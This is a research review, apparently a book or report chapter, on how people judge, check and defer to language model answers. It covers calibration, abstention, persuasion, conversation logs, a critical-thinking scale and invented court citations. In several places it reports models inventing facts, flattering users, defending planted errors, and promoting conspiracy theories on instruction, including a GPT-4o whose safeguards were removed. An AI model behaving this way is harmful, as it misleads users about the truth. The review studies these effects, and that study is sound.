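A rating given seconds after a conversation may record only a passing impression. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, reported that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief among 2,190 conspiracy believers by about 20%, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Effects beyond the theory under discussion are less certain. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), conversations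 in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in 2025 reduced conspiracy beliefs about those events. One to two months later, however, only some analyses showed less belief in other conspiracy theories.

Follow-ups are harder to run when the model has argued for something false, because the debriefing corrects the belief before researchers can measure how long it would have lasted. Researchers therefore know much less about how long people keep the false beliefs they get from a model.

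### A model's certainty and its readers' confidence

Researchers learn more from confidence ratings when they can compare them with the truth. Suppose the manager reads 100 answers from the model and says how likely each is to be right. She gives 60 of them a 90% chance, and 45 of those (75%) are right. She gives the other 40 a 60% chance, and 20 of those (50%) are right. A calibration curve plots confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. With perfect calibration, every point would lie on the diagonal, but both of hers lie below it because she is overconfident at both levels.

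The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers:

ECE = 0.6 × |0.90 − 0.75| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.50| = 0.13

This error would be the same if she were underconfident by the same amounts. It also doesn't measure whether she rates right answers higher than wrong ones. Researchers measure that with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The manager's AUC is 0.63, counting ties as half. Like d′, AUC does not depend on how readily she believes answers in general.

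*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used both measures to compare models with their readers. A model assigns probabilities to possible answers, but users normally see only its text. The researchers extracted the probability each model assigned to its own answer. They then showed people the question and the model's explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

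| Model | AUC of the model's own probabilities | AUC of readers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but readers of the explanations did little better than chance. Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on the exam questions. Some of that overestimate may have arisen because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, which lowered accuracy to 55% for GPT-3.5 and 50% for PaLM 2. Readers who expected the models' usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. But the choice of questions doesn't explain readers' low AUC, since the models' own probabilities did much better on the same questions.

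In a second experiment, the explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers adjusted their confidence accordingly. Readers were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the probability the model assigned to its answer, readers' ratings were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

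But participants' own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate in these cases. Most participants did not know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one, and they had to choose one of the options. In everyday life, someone who doubts an answer can look it up or say "I don't know".

### Why people stop saying "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, reports five experiments with 3,132 people in which the main outcome was abstention. Each participant was asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would make something up. When they asked it about one character's pet, which is a cat,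 its answers included a monkey, a falcon and a dove.

In Study 1a, participants without AI abstained on 36% of the questions, and those who could consult the model abstained on 6%. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests in that study, so Study 1b used recorded answers. There, participants abstained on 44% of questions without AI and 3% with it. Studies 2 to 4 also varied payment by randomly assigning half of the participants to gain 10 cents for each right answer, lose 10 cents for each wrong one and get nothing for abstaining.

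| | Abstained, no AI | Abstained, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Study 2 without payment, access to AI raised the share of wrong answers from 55% to 89%. About half of the additional errors replaced abstentions, and the rest replaced correct answers that participants would have given without the model.

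Even some of the 10% of answers that were correct may have come from the model. Under the researchers' marking scheme, one of the 18 recorded answers was acceptable (a green turtle) and another was partly right (a white uniform with the wrong trim). Someone who copied all 18 would have scored between about 6% and 11%, depending on how they wrote down the uniform's colour.

Participants in Study 2 also rated their confidence after each question, from 0 to 100. Without AI or payment, average confidence was 29.6, close to the 28% they got right. With AI it was 75.9, although they got only 10% right.

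Payment had a modest effect. In Study 3, where a reminder of the payment rule appeared with every question, participants with AI abstained slightly more and asked for advice on 4.5 questions instead of 5.3. In Study 2, where they read the rule only once, payment had no significant effect on abstention. The researchers had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of payment on abstention, but none of the three studies supported this. In Study 4, participants saw the advice without asking for it, and abstention fell just as far.

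The payment rule works as a bet, so it helps to show what participants believed. In Study 2, participants with both AI and payment abstained on only 2% of questions, and their average confidence was 73.5. Under the rule, their answers cost them about 6 cents per question on average. They risked money on these answers, which suggests that most of them believed what they wrote. But abstention doesn't track confidence exactly, since paid participants without AI still answered 79% of the questions with an average confidence of only 37.7.

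Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this deference cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants didn't know that, since they received no feedback and weren't told which model they were using. In July 2026 the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three were wrong about the car a character drives in an Italian comedy, but they answered most of the other questions correctly. Someone used to models of that quality had good reason to be about 76% confident.

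The experiments therefore show that people stop abstaining when a model supplies an answer, but they don't show that people believed the model more than their evidence warranted. Experimenters could test this with a small change, showing each participant two conflicting recorded answers to the same question. Anyone who reads that the pet is a monkey and then that it is a falcon has clear evidence that the model doesn't know. If people still rarely abstained, that would suggest credulity.

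The abstention figures also depend on how researchers collect and code them. Participants without AI or payment abstained much less in Study 2 (17%) than in Study 3 (32%). The main difference for them was that Study 3 didn't include a question about confidence, which the researchers suspect had encouraged guessing. Future studies could measure this effect by asking only a random half of participants for confidence ratings. The researchers also counted blank answers and random typing as abstention. Bored participants might leave a box empty if they had no AI but copy the advice if they did, so part of the difference between the two groups may reflect effort.

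### Learning how far to trust an adviser

Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn to discount a bad adviser, and whether they need feedback to do so. In each of four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions, rated their confidence and then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. During the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. In the fifth conversation, it argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched answers.

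People who are unsure may switch answers without being persuaded. Jones and colleagues estimated the probability of such a chance switch as (1 − c)/2, where c is the participant's initial confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate is therefore 50% for someone with no confidence and falls to zero for someone who is certain. The first two experiments used the question each participant was least sure about, and the chance rate in the first was about 40%. The third used the correct answer each participant was surest of. Confidence in those answers averaged 95%, so the chance rate was only about 3%.

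| | Switched after an always-right model | Switched after a half-right model | Switched after an always-wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: unsure, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: unsure, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: sure and correct, with feedback | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3: sure and correct, no feedback | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

When people received feedback, they relied far more on the always-right model than on the always-wrong one. Without feedback, the model's accuracy made no significant difference to how much they relied on it, and the always-wrong model led 48% of people to give up a correct answer they had been sure of.

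In the third experiment, the model's final answer was always false, so 67% of participants abandoned a correct answer because of a model that had been right four times in a row. Relying on an adviser with a good record is reasonable, but it makes the adviser's occasional errors more persuasive.

Participants' opinions of the model did not always match what they did. In the first experiment, they rated the always-wrong model's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average, yet it persuaded 61% of them. In the second, participants without feedback noticed that the always-wrong model made more mistakes than the always-right one, but they followed both equally often. A questionnaire alone would have suggested that they had learned to be careful. Even participants who received feedback could not tell whether the model was making honest mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

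The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants arguing for an assigned answer. All participants received feedback. GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people when it had always been right before and 55% when it had been right half the time, while human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%. When the adviser disagreed with people in the first conversation, 83% followed GPT-5 and 50% followed a human. People's trust in the model was therefore high before it had any record, and feedback mainly reduced that trust when the model made mistakes.

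The human advisers may have gained little from a good record because they explained their answers badly. Their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's, and they used mathematics in 13% of conversations, compared with 59% for GPT-5. Even when they argued for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

The researchers did not tell people whether their adviser was human. Of those who talked to GPT-5, 94% identified it as AI. Those who talked to a human could not tell whether the adviser was a person or a machine, and about half were persuaded whichever they thought it was. That suggests the arguments mattered more than the adviser's identity, although the sample was small.

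Jones and colleagues also coded the persuasion strategies in 3,563 conversations. When a model's first message flattered a participant who disagreed with it, the odds of persuasion were about 2.5 times as high. They adjusted for how the participant had opened the conversation, including whether they disagreed openly. But they did not assign flattery at random, so the model may have flattered people who already seemed willing to change their minds. Flattery is unlikely to be the main reason models persuade people. GPT-5 was still very persuasive, though it flattered participants in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5, which the earlier experiments used.

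These results may overstate what happens in ordinary use. Jones and colleagues told the models to be as persuasive as possible, allowed them to invent facts, and did not pay participants for correct answers. They also measured belief immediately after each conversation, so the changes may not have lasted.

### Persuasion and credulity

A large change of belief is not in itself a sign of credulity. If the manager changes her mind after the model quotes the rows of the sales table that show falling online sales, she is responding to evidence, and it would be less reasonable for her not to.

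*Just the Facts* varied the conversation to test whether evidence made it persuasive. The first of its two experiments used GPT-4.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Model informs instead of persuading | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Researchers present it as a debate | 11.9 |
| Model uses no evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

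In the last version, the model still told participants that the theory was false, but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to empathy. This version had about a third of the standard effect, though it should have worked about as well as the others if participants had simply deferred to AI. In the second experiment, which used GPT-5.2, a single message with evidence that addressed the participant's own reasons produced about 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

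When the researchers combined the second experiment with their two earlier ones, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more. But even people with fairly low trust moved about 11 points more than a comparison group. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the arguments, and the participants were not especially credulous for accepting them.

However, people can respond to evidence without being able to tell whether it is genuine. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. A random half talked to a model that argued against the theory, and the rest talked to one that argued for it. With a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed, belief fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory and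 rose by 13.6 when it argued for it. The standard version had similar effects.

Participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them, and said they learned more from the arguments in favour. Yet about a quarter of the checkable claims that the unrestricted model made in favour of the theories were false. The researchers conclude that people respond to claims that look like facts, because they can't verify them during a conversation.

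Whether this counts as credulity depends on what evidence the participants had. If chatbots had usually given them accurate information, they had some reason to take specific claims seriously. But a conspiracy theory needs strong evidence, and many participants became more confident after reading claims they had not checked.

The participants showed some signs of discernment. Arguments against a theory shifted belief by 40 points or more in 16% of people, compared with 7% for arguments in favour. When a model later corrected the false claims, belief fell to about six points below where it had started. Participants were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the last experiment, they wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. The share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after arguments against it,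 but rose by no more than nine points with any model after arguments in favour. Measuring only what people repeat would therefore underestimate how much false arguments had changed their beliefs.

People's final beliefs also depended on the model's restrictions. When the researchers told GPT-4o to promote the theories using only accurate arguments, belief rose by just 4.6 points, partly because the model sometimes argued against them instead. In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 followed instructions to promote the theories and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other way, and belief fell by 14 points. Participants with GPT-5.2 ended up with more accurate beliefs because of how the model behaved, not because they were better judges of evidence.

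To measure credulity itself, a researcher would have to vary the quality of the evidence and test whether belief changes with it. Everyone could read an argument of the same style and length for the same conclusion, but a random half would get a version with a flaw that careful readers could find in the text, such as a percentage that doesn't match the figures beside it. The flawed version should be less convincing to people who weigh evidence, but just as convincing to credulous people.

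Jones and colleagues' results offer a rough version of this comparison. True arguments had an advantage of about 17 percentage points among people who had been 90% confident in their original answer, but only about one point among those who had been 50% confident. People are most likely to ask a model about subjects they don't know, so they will often lack the knowledge that would help them recognise a false argument.

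## Measuring scrutiny in everyday use

In most of these experiments, researchers chose the questions and participants had little to lose by getting them wrong. The kitchenware manager chooses her own questions, knows her products well and will be held responsible if a launch fails. She may therefore check the model's answers more carefully than a participant would, but she may also check them less carefully because nobody is watching. To find out, researchers have to study ordinary use, where they don't control the model's answers and usually don't know which ones are wrong. They can look at conversations, at what people do on screen, at what people report about themselves, and at errors that became public.

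### What users type next

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studies how often users question a model's answers, using two public collections of conversations. ShareChat contains conversations that people shared publicly, and the paper analyses those with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to let researchers collect them.

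Biswas and Lin split the conversations into pairs of a model's answer and the user's next message. The language model Qwen3-30B-A3B then gave each of 489,283 pairs one of four labels. To test the labels, a human reviewer who couldn't see them coded 650 of the pairs.

| Label | What the user's next message does | Example, after the model states that online sales grew | Labels the reviewer agreed with |
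|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting | Carries on without questioning the answer | "Now draft the launch plan" | 81% |
| Checking | Asks for evidence, reasons or confirmation | "Which rows show that?" | 89% |
| Challenging | Disputes the answer or proposes another | "The table has them falling" | 92% |
| Not qualifying | Doesn't respond to a checkable claim, or is too vague to interpret | "ok" | 92% |

A message that both asks for evidence and disputes the answer counts as challenging. In 368,644 pairs, about three-quarters of the total, the user responded to something checkable. Users checked or challenged the answer, which Biswas and Lin call scrutiny, in 28.7% of these replies (30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat).

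People may have scrutinized some of the other 71.3% of answers without showing it in the chat. Suppose the manager reads that online sales grew, opens the sales table, finds that the model is right and types "Now draft the launch plan". Her message gets the same label as it would if she had never opened the table. If she finds that the model is wrong, she may correct her own plan without telling it. The collections contain no record of clicks on links or activity in other windows, so they cannot be used to detect this kind of checking.

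The method also leaves out the last answer in a conversation if the user never replied to it, and that may be the answer the user acted on. The pairs come from 98,007 conversations. If each ended with an answer, about one answer in six is missing. Conversations with only one answer are missing entirely, so the data would not include the manager who asks where to launch her jar, reads the reply and closes the window.

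The scrutiny rate is also uncertain because the reviewer disagreed with some of the labels, including 19% of the "accepting" ones. If those replies were all really checks or challenges, the true rate would be about 42%. If instead the disputed checks and challenges were all really acceptances, it would be about 26%. Biswas and Lin selected pairs for review by the label they had received, so they could estimate how many labels were wrong but not how many checks and challenges the model had missed. Because they used only one reviewer, they also can't tell whether another person would have judged the labels the same way.

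A user can challenge an answer without suspecting an error. If the model recommends a name for the jar and the manager proposes a different one, her reply can count as a challenge even though she is only expressing a preference. Biswas and Lin also did not judge whether the answers were correct, so a user who disputes a correct answer counts as scrutinising it.

### Where scrutiny occurs

Users varied in how much they scrutinised answers. In the most sceptical tenth of the 18,847 conversations with at least five qualifying replies, users checked or challenged more than 70% of the answers. About 14% of conversations that began with a technical problem were in that tenth, compared with 5% of those that began with a writing task.

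One explanation is that technical users are more sceptical. Another is that they notice errors without looking for them, because a crash shows that the model's code was wrong. If the second explanation is right, the scrutiny rate partly measures how often models make obvious mistakes, and it would fall as models improve even if users stayed just as careful.

Users who had just questioned an answer were about 25 percentage points more likely to question the next one, but most of this gap came from differences between conversations. When Biswas and Lin compared replies within the same conversation, the gap nearly disappeared, and it was only about four points in conversations with ten or more qualifying replies. This gives little evidence that catching one error makes people more alert. The transcripts don't show whether the sceptical conversations had warier users, harder questions or worse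 answers.

Users also had little to check answers against. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of answers invoked an outside authority, such as research or experts, but only 1.33% gave a web address. The first figure is probably too high, because it comes from a search for set phrases, and only about two-thirds of the roughly 20 matches that the reviewer examined actually invoked an authority. Correcting for this would reduce the figure to about 21%, still about 16 times the share with an address. The second figure may be too low, because a shared transcript can omit sources that the user saw in a side panel.

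A manager who reads "market research suggests" with no link has to find the research before she can check it. Users were more likely to check or challenge an answer that included a web address, but they may have been asking about subjects where they wanted evidence anyway. Expressions of uncertainty made much less difference. They raised the odds of a user checking an answer instead of accepting it by about 10%, and the odds of a challenge by about 4%.

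### Finished work and ordinary answers

When a model produces a finished document or program, users may question it less than they would an ordinary answer. *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), by Claude's maker Anthropic, compares the two. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4 look for 11 behaviours in 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. In 12.3% of them, Claude had produced what the company calls an artefact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool.

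| Behaviour | Difference in conversations with an artefact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| User clarifies the goal | +14.7 |
| User specifies a format | +14.5 |
| User points out missing context | −5.2 |
| User checks facts | −3.7 |
| User questions the model's reasoning | −3.1 |

People who asked for an artefact gave more instructions but questioned the result less. Anthropic suggests that polished work may look as if it needs no checking. It also points out that users may test artefacts elsewhere, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague, and that accuracy matters less for some artefacts, such as a screen design. We can't tell from the conversations which of these explanations apply.

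These differences are easy to misread. The 3.1 figure is the gap between two percentages, but ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported that only 3.1% of users were likely to question the artefacts that AI produced. The gap doesn't show how many users question them, since a fall from 20% to 16.9% and a fall from 5% to 1.9% would both produce it.

Anthropic also found that users were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning in conversations where they built on earlier answers. The company therefore advises people to stay in the conversation and ask follow-up questions. However, it recorded only whether each behaviour occurred at least once in a conversation. Longer conversations give users more chances to question Claude's reasoning, so the rate could be higher in them even if users were no more careful about each answer.

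### What people do on screen

Records of mouse and keyboard activity can show some of the checking that never appears in a chat. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 77 people to do three kinds of task with a version of GPT-4 that gave them planted misinformation. Participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word science article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They had 15 minutes for each task and could use a search engine.

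A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses of more than three seconds. The researchers measured overreliance in the summary and the trip plan by how many planted errors remained. For the survival items, they compared the ranking each person made with the model's help to a ranking made without it.

They then cut the recordings into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds and had a program group similar windows. Of the 154 groups it found, they kept 54 whose average overreliance matched that of further recordings they had set aside. In 18 of these, overreliance was clearly high or low. The researchers read typical sequences from the groups and identified five patterns.

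| Behaviour | Task | People with high overreliance | People with low overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Trip | Copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
| Reading the task | Summary, trip | Did not show this pattern | Read the task page closely near the start |
| Consulting the answer | Survival items | Returned to the model's answer for each item | Read the answer, then ranked the items by themselves |
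| Editing | Summary | Scrolled quickly and pasted long blocks | Placed the cursor precisely and changed details |
| Hesitating | Survival items | Paused, then wrote and revised questions to the model | Did not show this pattern |

The last pattern, which covered nine people, complicates the evidence from conversation logs. These participants suspected an error and questioned the model, for example by objecting that the moon has no air. Biswas and Lin would count such a message as scrutiny, but Liu and colleagues found it among people who ended up following the wrong answer. One participant recalled explaining a disagreement to the model, "and it convinced me". The researchers had told the model to defend its errors, so another model might have admitted them. Even so, asking a model whether it is sure is a much weaker check than consulting another source, and a study should record the two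 separately.

The patterns are not yet reliable enough to identify careless users. Liu and colleagues gave each person one overreliance score per task and applied it to every window, even if the person was careless one minute and careful the next. Most of the patterns appeared in only one task. People may also have pasted quickly because they were short of time or had little interest in the exercise. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance. A company that counted its employees' pastes would flag an analyst who checks a paragraph against a printed report and then pastes it unchanged.

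A better trace records whether the user opened the source needed to check the answer. For a claim about last year's sales, that means recording whether the manager opened the sales table between reading the answer and using it. Opening the table doesn't prove that she read the right row, but if she never opened it and had no other copy, she can't have compared the answer with it.

### Asking people whether they check

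A questionnaire can cover checks that leave no trace on a computer, such as a phone call to the warehouse. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) summarises a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, in which 319 knowledge workers described 936 examples of using generative AI at work. The workers reported less critical thinking when they were more confident that the AI could do the task, and more when they were confident in their own ability to do it or to evaluate the result. Their general trust in AI made no significant difference.

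Lee and colleagues also found that the workers' critical thinking had changed in nature. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (Zahra, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the workers described shifting from producing material to verifying information, combining answers and overseeing the task. Someone who writes less but checks more may therefore be thinking just as critically.

The results fit the idea that confidence in a model makes people careless, but they don't establish it. Workers may be most confident in the AI on easy tasks, where there is less to check. And since the same people rated both their confidence and their critical thinking, those who think they are capable may have rated themselves highly on both.

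Lee and colleagues asked about particular pieces of work, but Akgun and Toker used a less specific measure of critical thinking. They asked 891 students in the United States and Türkiye a single yes-or-no question about whether they had ever thought reflectively or critically while using AI on an academic task, for instance by assessing the quality of its output. Students could truthfully answer yes whether they had checked one sentence of an essay or every sentence.

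People report their own checking badly, partly because they misremember it, like the pilots who recalled confirmatory cues that had never been there. A skipped check is also hard to remember, because nothing happened. The manager might recall the afternoon she caught a mistake in the sales figures but not the 30 answers she pasted without checking, and conclude that she usually checks.

People also interpret the words in a questionnaire differently. One person may use "checking" to mean reading an answer through and finding it plausible, while another means comparing it with a source. "Often" might mean every day to one person and half the time to another. And employees have a reason to tell their employer that they are careful.

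*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on whether people notice a chatbot's errors. It separates scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). All 18 studies in its comparison examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. The authors warn against using satisfaction or confidence as a substitute for these measures. In one of the studies, people were happier with a search tool based on a language model even when it made their decisions less accurate.

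### A scale for critical thinking in AI use

*Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to improve on single questions. The researchers adapted 90 statements from existing questionnaires on critical thinking, and three experts reduced these to 30. In four rounds, 24 other people tried to match each statement to the trait it was meant to measure. The researchers reworded or dropped the confusing statements, leaving 27.

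They then gave the 27 statements to 270 American adults and looked for groups of statements that people tended to answer alike. Three groups emerged, and the final scale has 13 statements:

- **Verification (5 statements).** For example, "I try to check whether AI content is reliable".
- **Motivation (4 statements).** These ask whether the person tries to understand how AI produces its answers.
- **Reflection (4 statements).** These concern the effects of AI on society, ethics and the environment.

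People rate each statement from 1 to 5. The overall score is the average of the scores for the three groups of statements, so verification makes up only a third of it. Someone who scores 2 for verification and 5 for the other two groups gets 4.0 overall, while someone who scores 5 for verification and 2 for the others gets 3.0, despite reporting much more checking. A researcher who wants to study checking should use the verification score by itself.

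The same three groups appeared in two further samples, of 376 and 290 people. Scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.70 between sittings a week apart and 0.65 after two weeks. They had almost no correlation (0.01) with a measure of how much people try to make a good impression. That is reassuring, but the participants were anonymous and online, so they had less reason to exaggerate than employees answering their employer. The low correlation also doesn't rule out honest mistakes of memory.

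Lau and colleagues tested whether the scale predicts behavior by asking 191 participants to judge whether 12 statements from a chatbot were true. Half were false. Each statement came with a relevant link, an irrelevant link, a broken link or no link. Participants who scored higher on the scale judged more statements correctly, but the relationship was weak. One extra point on the five-point scale was associated with less than one extra correct answer out of 12, and scale scores accounted for about 6% of the variation in accuracy.

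Even this result doesn't show that high scorers checked more. The researchers didn't record checking but asked participants afterwards how much they had done, and scale scores accounted for only about 2% of the differences in those reports. High scorers did especially well on statements without a useful link. Lau and colleagues infer that these participants looked for evidence elsewhere, but high scorers may have known more to begin with or been less inclined to answer "Unsure", which counted as wrong.

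The scale is useful for comparing groups of people in research. A company can't use it to find out how many answers its staff check, because an average of 3.8 for verification doesn't correspond to any particular share of answers. Scores may also rise without any change in ability. Zahra and colleagues taught a statistics course in which 14 students used ChatGPT as a thinking partner. By the end, the students rated themselves higher on eight of nine aspects of AI literacy, but their results on a standard test of critical thinking had not changed. The study was small and had no comparison group, so it is only a reason to be cautious about relying on self-ratings.

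### Invented citations in court

Court filings provide some of the clearest examples outside the laboratory of people accepting a language model's output without checking it. Language models sometimes invent legal cases, and anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a case exists. When a lawyer files a brief that cites an invented case, either nobody checked or somebody ignored the result.

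In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin lists court decisions that found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The list had 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, found 2,184 cases on it on 12 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States. The list therefore grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and about five a day after that.

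These figures don't show that lawyers are becoming more careless. The number of listed cases is the product of several quantities:

listed cases = court filings × share prepared with AI × share of those in which the AI invented something × share in which nobody removed it × share in which a court noticed and wrote about it × share that Charlotin found

Only the fourth quantity measures unchecked acceptance, and it could fall while the count rose. Suppose 10,000 filings in one year contain an invented citation in their first draft, and 100 of them end up on the list. The next year, many more people use AI, so there are 60,000 such drafts, and 300 end up on the list. The count has tripled, but the rate has fallen from 1% to 0.5%. Nobody can calculate the rate without the number of drafts, and Charlotin does not claim to cover every false citation or every use of AI in court.

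eDiscovery Today considers whether the increase might reflect better detection, and doubts it because few cases from earlier years have come to light. But if judges in 2023 weren't looking for invented citations, they wrote no decisions about them, and there is nothing for anyone to find now.

One of the other quantities, the tools' error rate, has a rough estimate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which specialised legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Some of those tools have probably improved since, and the estimate does not show how often lawyers let the errors through.

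The list also mixes people representing themselves (885 of the American cases, by Vaquill's count) with lawyers (587). Lawyers have a professional duty to check citations and the means to do it, while people without a lawyer may not know how. A false citation also doesn't prove that the person who filed it believed it was real. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the court fined the lawyers $5,000 and found that they had acted in bad faith, partly through "conscious avoidance", meaning that they had avoided finding out whether the citations were real.

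To estimate a rate, researchers could draw a random sample of filings and look up every citation. That would show how many filings contain invented cases, including those that no judge noticed. They would still need to know which filings people had prepared with AI, and how many invented cases lawyers had removed before filing.

### A worked choice for a company

If the kitchenware company wants to know how often its staff accept the model's answers unchecked, it should start with its conversation logs, because they show the total number of answers, which the court cases don't. If staff receive 10,000 answers a month, the company could draw 400 at random and find out which ones staff used in their work. Suppose 180 of the 400 contained a checkable claim and ended up in an email, a document or a decision.

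For each of these 180, the company would look for evidence that the employee checked the claim. Asking the model "Are you sure?" would not count as a check. According to file records, the employee opened the relevant source in 54 cases. In the other 126, the company asks the employee the same day what, if anything, they did to check the claim. Asking about one answer from a few hours earlier relies much less on memory than asking about habits. In 36 cases, the employee describes a check that the computer couldn't record, such as a call to a supplier.

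If all 36 reports are true, staff accepted 90 of the 180 answers unchecked, or 50%. If none are, they accepted 126, or 70%. The company should report the whole range. Sampling error adds about seven percentage points at either end, and more if a few heavy users supplied many of the answers. The true figure could be even higher, since some people may have opened the source without reading it, or checked more carefully because they knew about the study.

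| Source | What the company should use it for |
|---|---|
| Conversation logs | Drawing a random sample of answers |
| File and screen records | Finding out whether the employee opened the relevant source |
| Same-day questions | Finding checks that left no record |
| Anonymous survey | Estimating how much staff use private accounts, which the logs miss |
| Critical thinking scale | Comparing groups of staff, not estimating how often they check |
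| Complaints and known errors | Learning what mistakes cost, not how common they are |

Reviewers should also check the 180 answers themselves. If they find nine errors, six still present in the finished work, the company knows that about 5% of the answers were wrong and that staff missed most of those errors. But nine errors are too few to estimate what share staff usually miss. To estimate that, the company would need to plant errors in an exercise with staff who had agreed to take part.

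The company should also separate the answers by what depended on them. Failing to check a birthday message does no harm, but it can misdirect a launch budget if the answer is a sales figure. If 40 of the 180 answers affected a price, a budget or a safety claim, and staff accepted 22 of those unchecked, the company should worry more about the 22 than about the overall percentage. Forty answers are too few for a precise estimate, so it could sample more of this kind next time.

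## Studying creativity and credulity together

The kitchenware company can now rate its managers' ideas and estimate how often they accept answers unchecked. But if it measures the two in different managers, it won't learn whether the managers who get the best ideas are also the ones who stop checking. A well-known experiment with management consultants had this limitation.

### The consulting-firm experiment

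In 2023, Boston Consulting Group and a team of university researchers tested how GPT-4 affected the work of 758 of the firm's junior consultants. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Each consultant did one task without AI, then a similar task under one of three randomly assigned conditions: no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with an overview of how to write prompts. Their performance could affect their bonuses.

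In one group, 385 consultants developed a shoe for a neglected market or sport. They answered up to 18 questions, from listing at least ten ideas to drafting a press release, and three MBA students graded each answer from 1 to 10. The other 373 consultants advised the head of a fictional company on which of its three brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet they received seemed to be enough by itself, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong unless the consultant guided it.

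| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe task: quality (out of 10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe task: questions completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand task: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand task: coherence of the advice (out of 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Brand task: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

The quality score covers analysis, writing and persuasion as well as creativity. For a closer measure of creativity, design students with footwear experience rated how creative each shoe idea was. Ideas from consultants without AI averaged 4.04, and those from consultants with GPT-4 scored about half a point higher. This gain of 12% to 14% was less than half the gain in overall quality.

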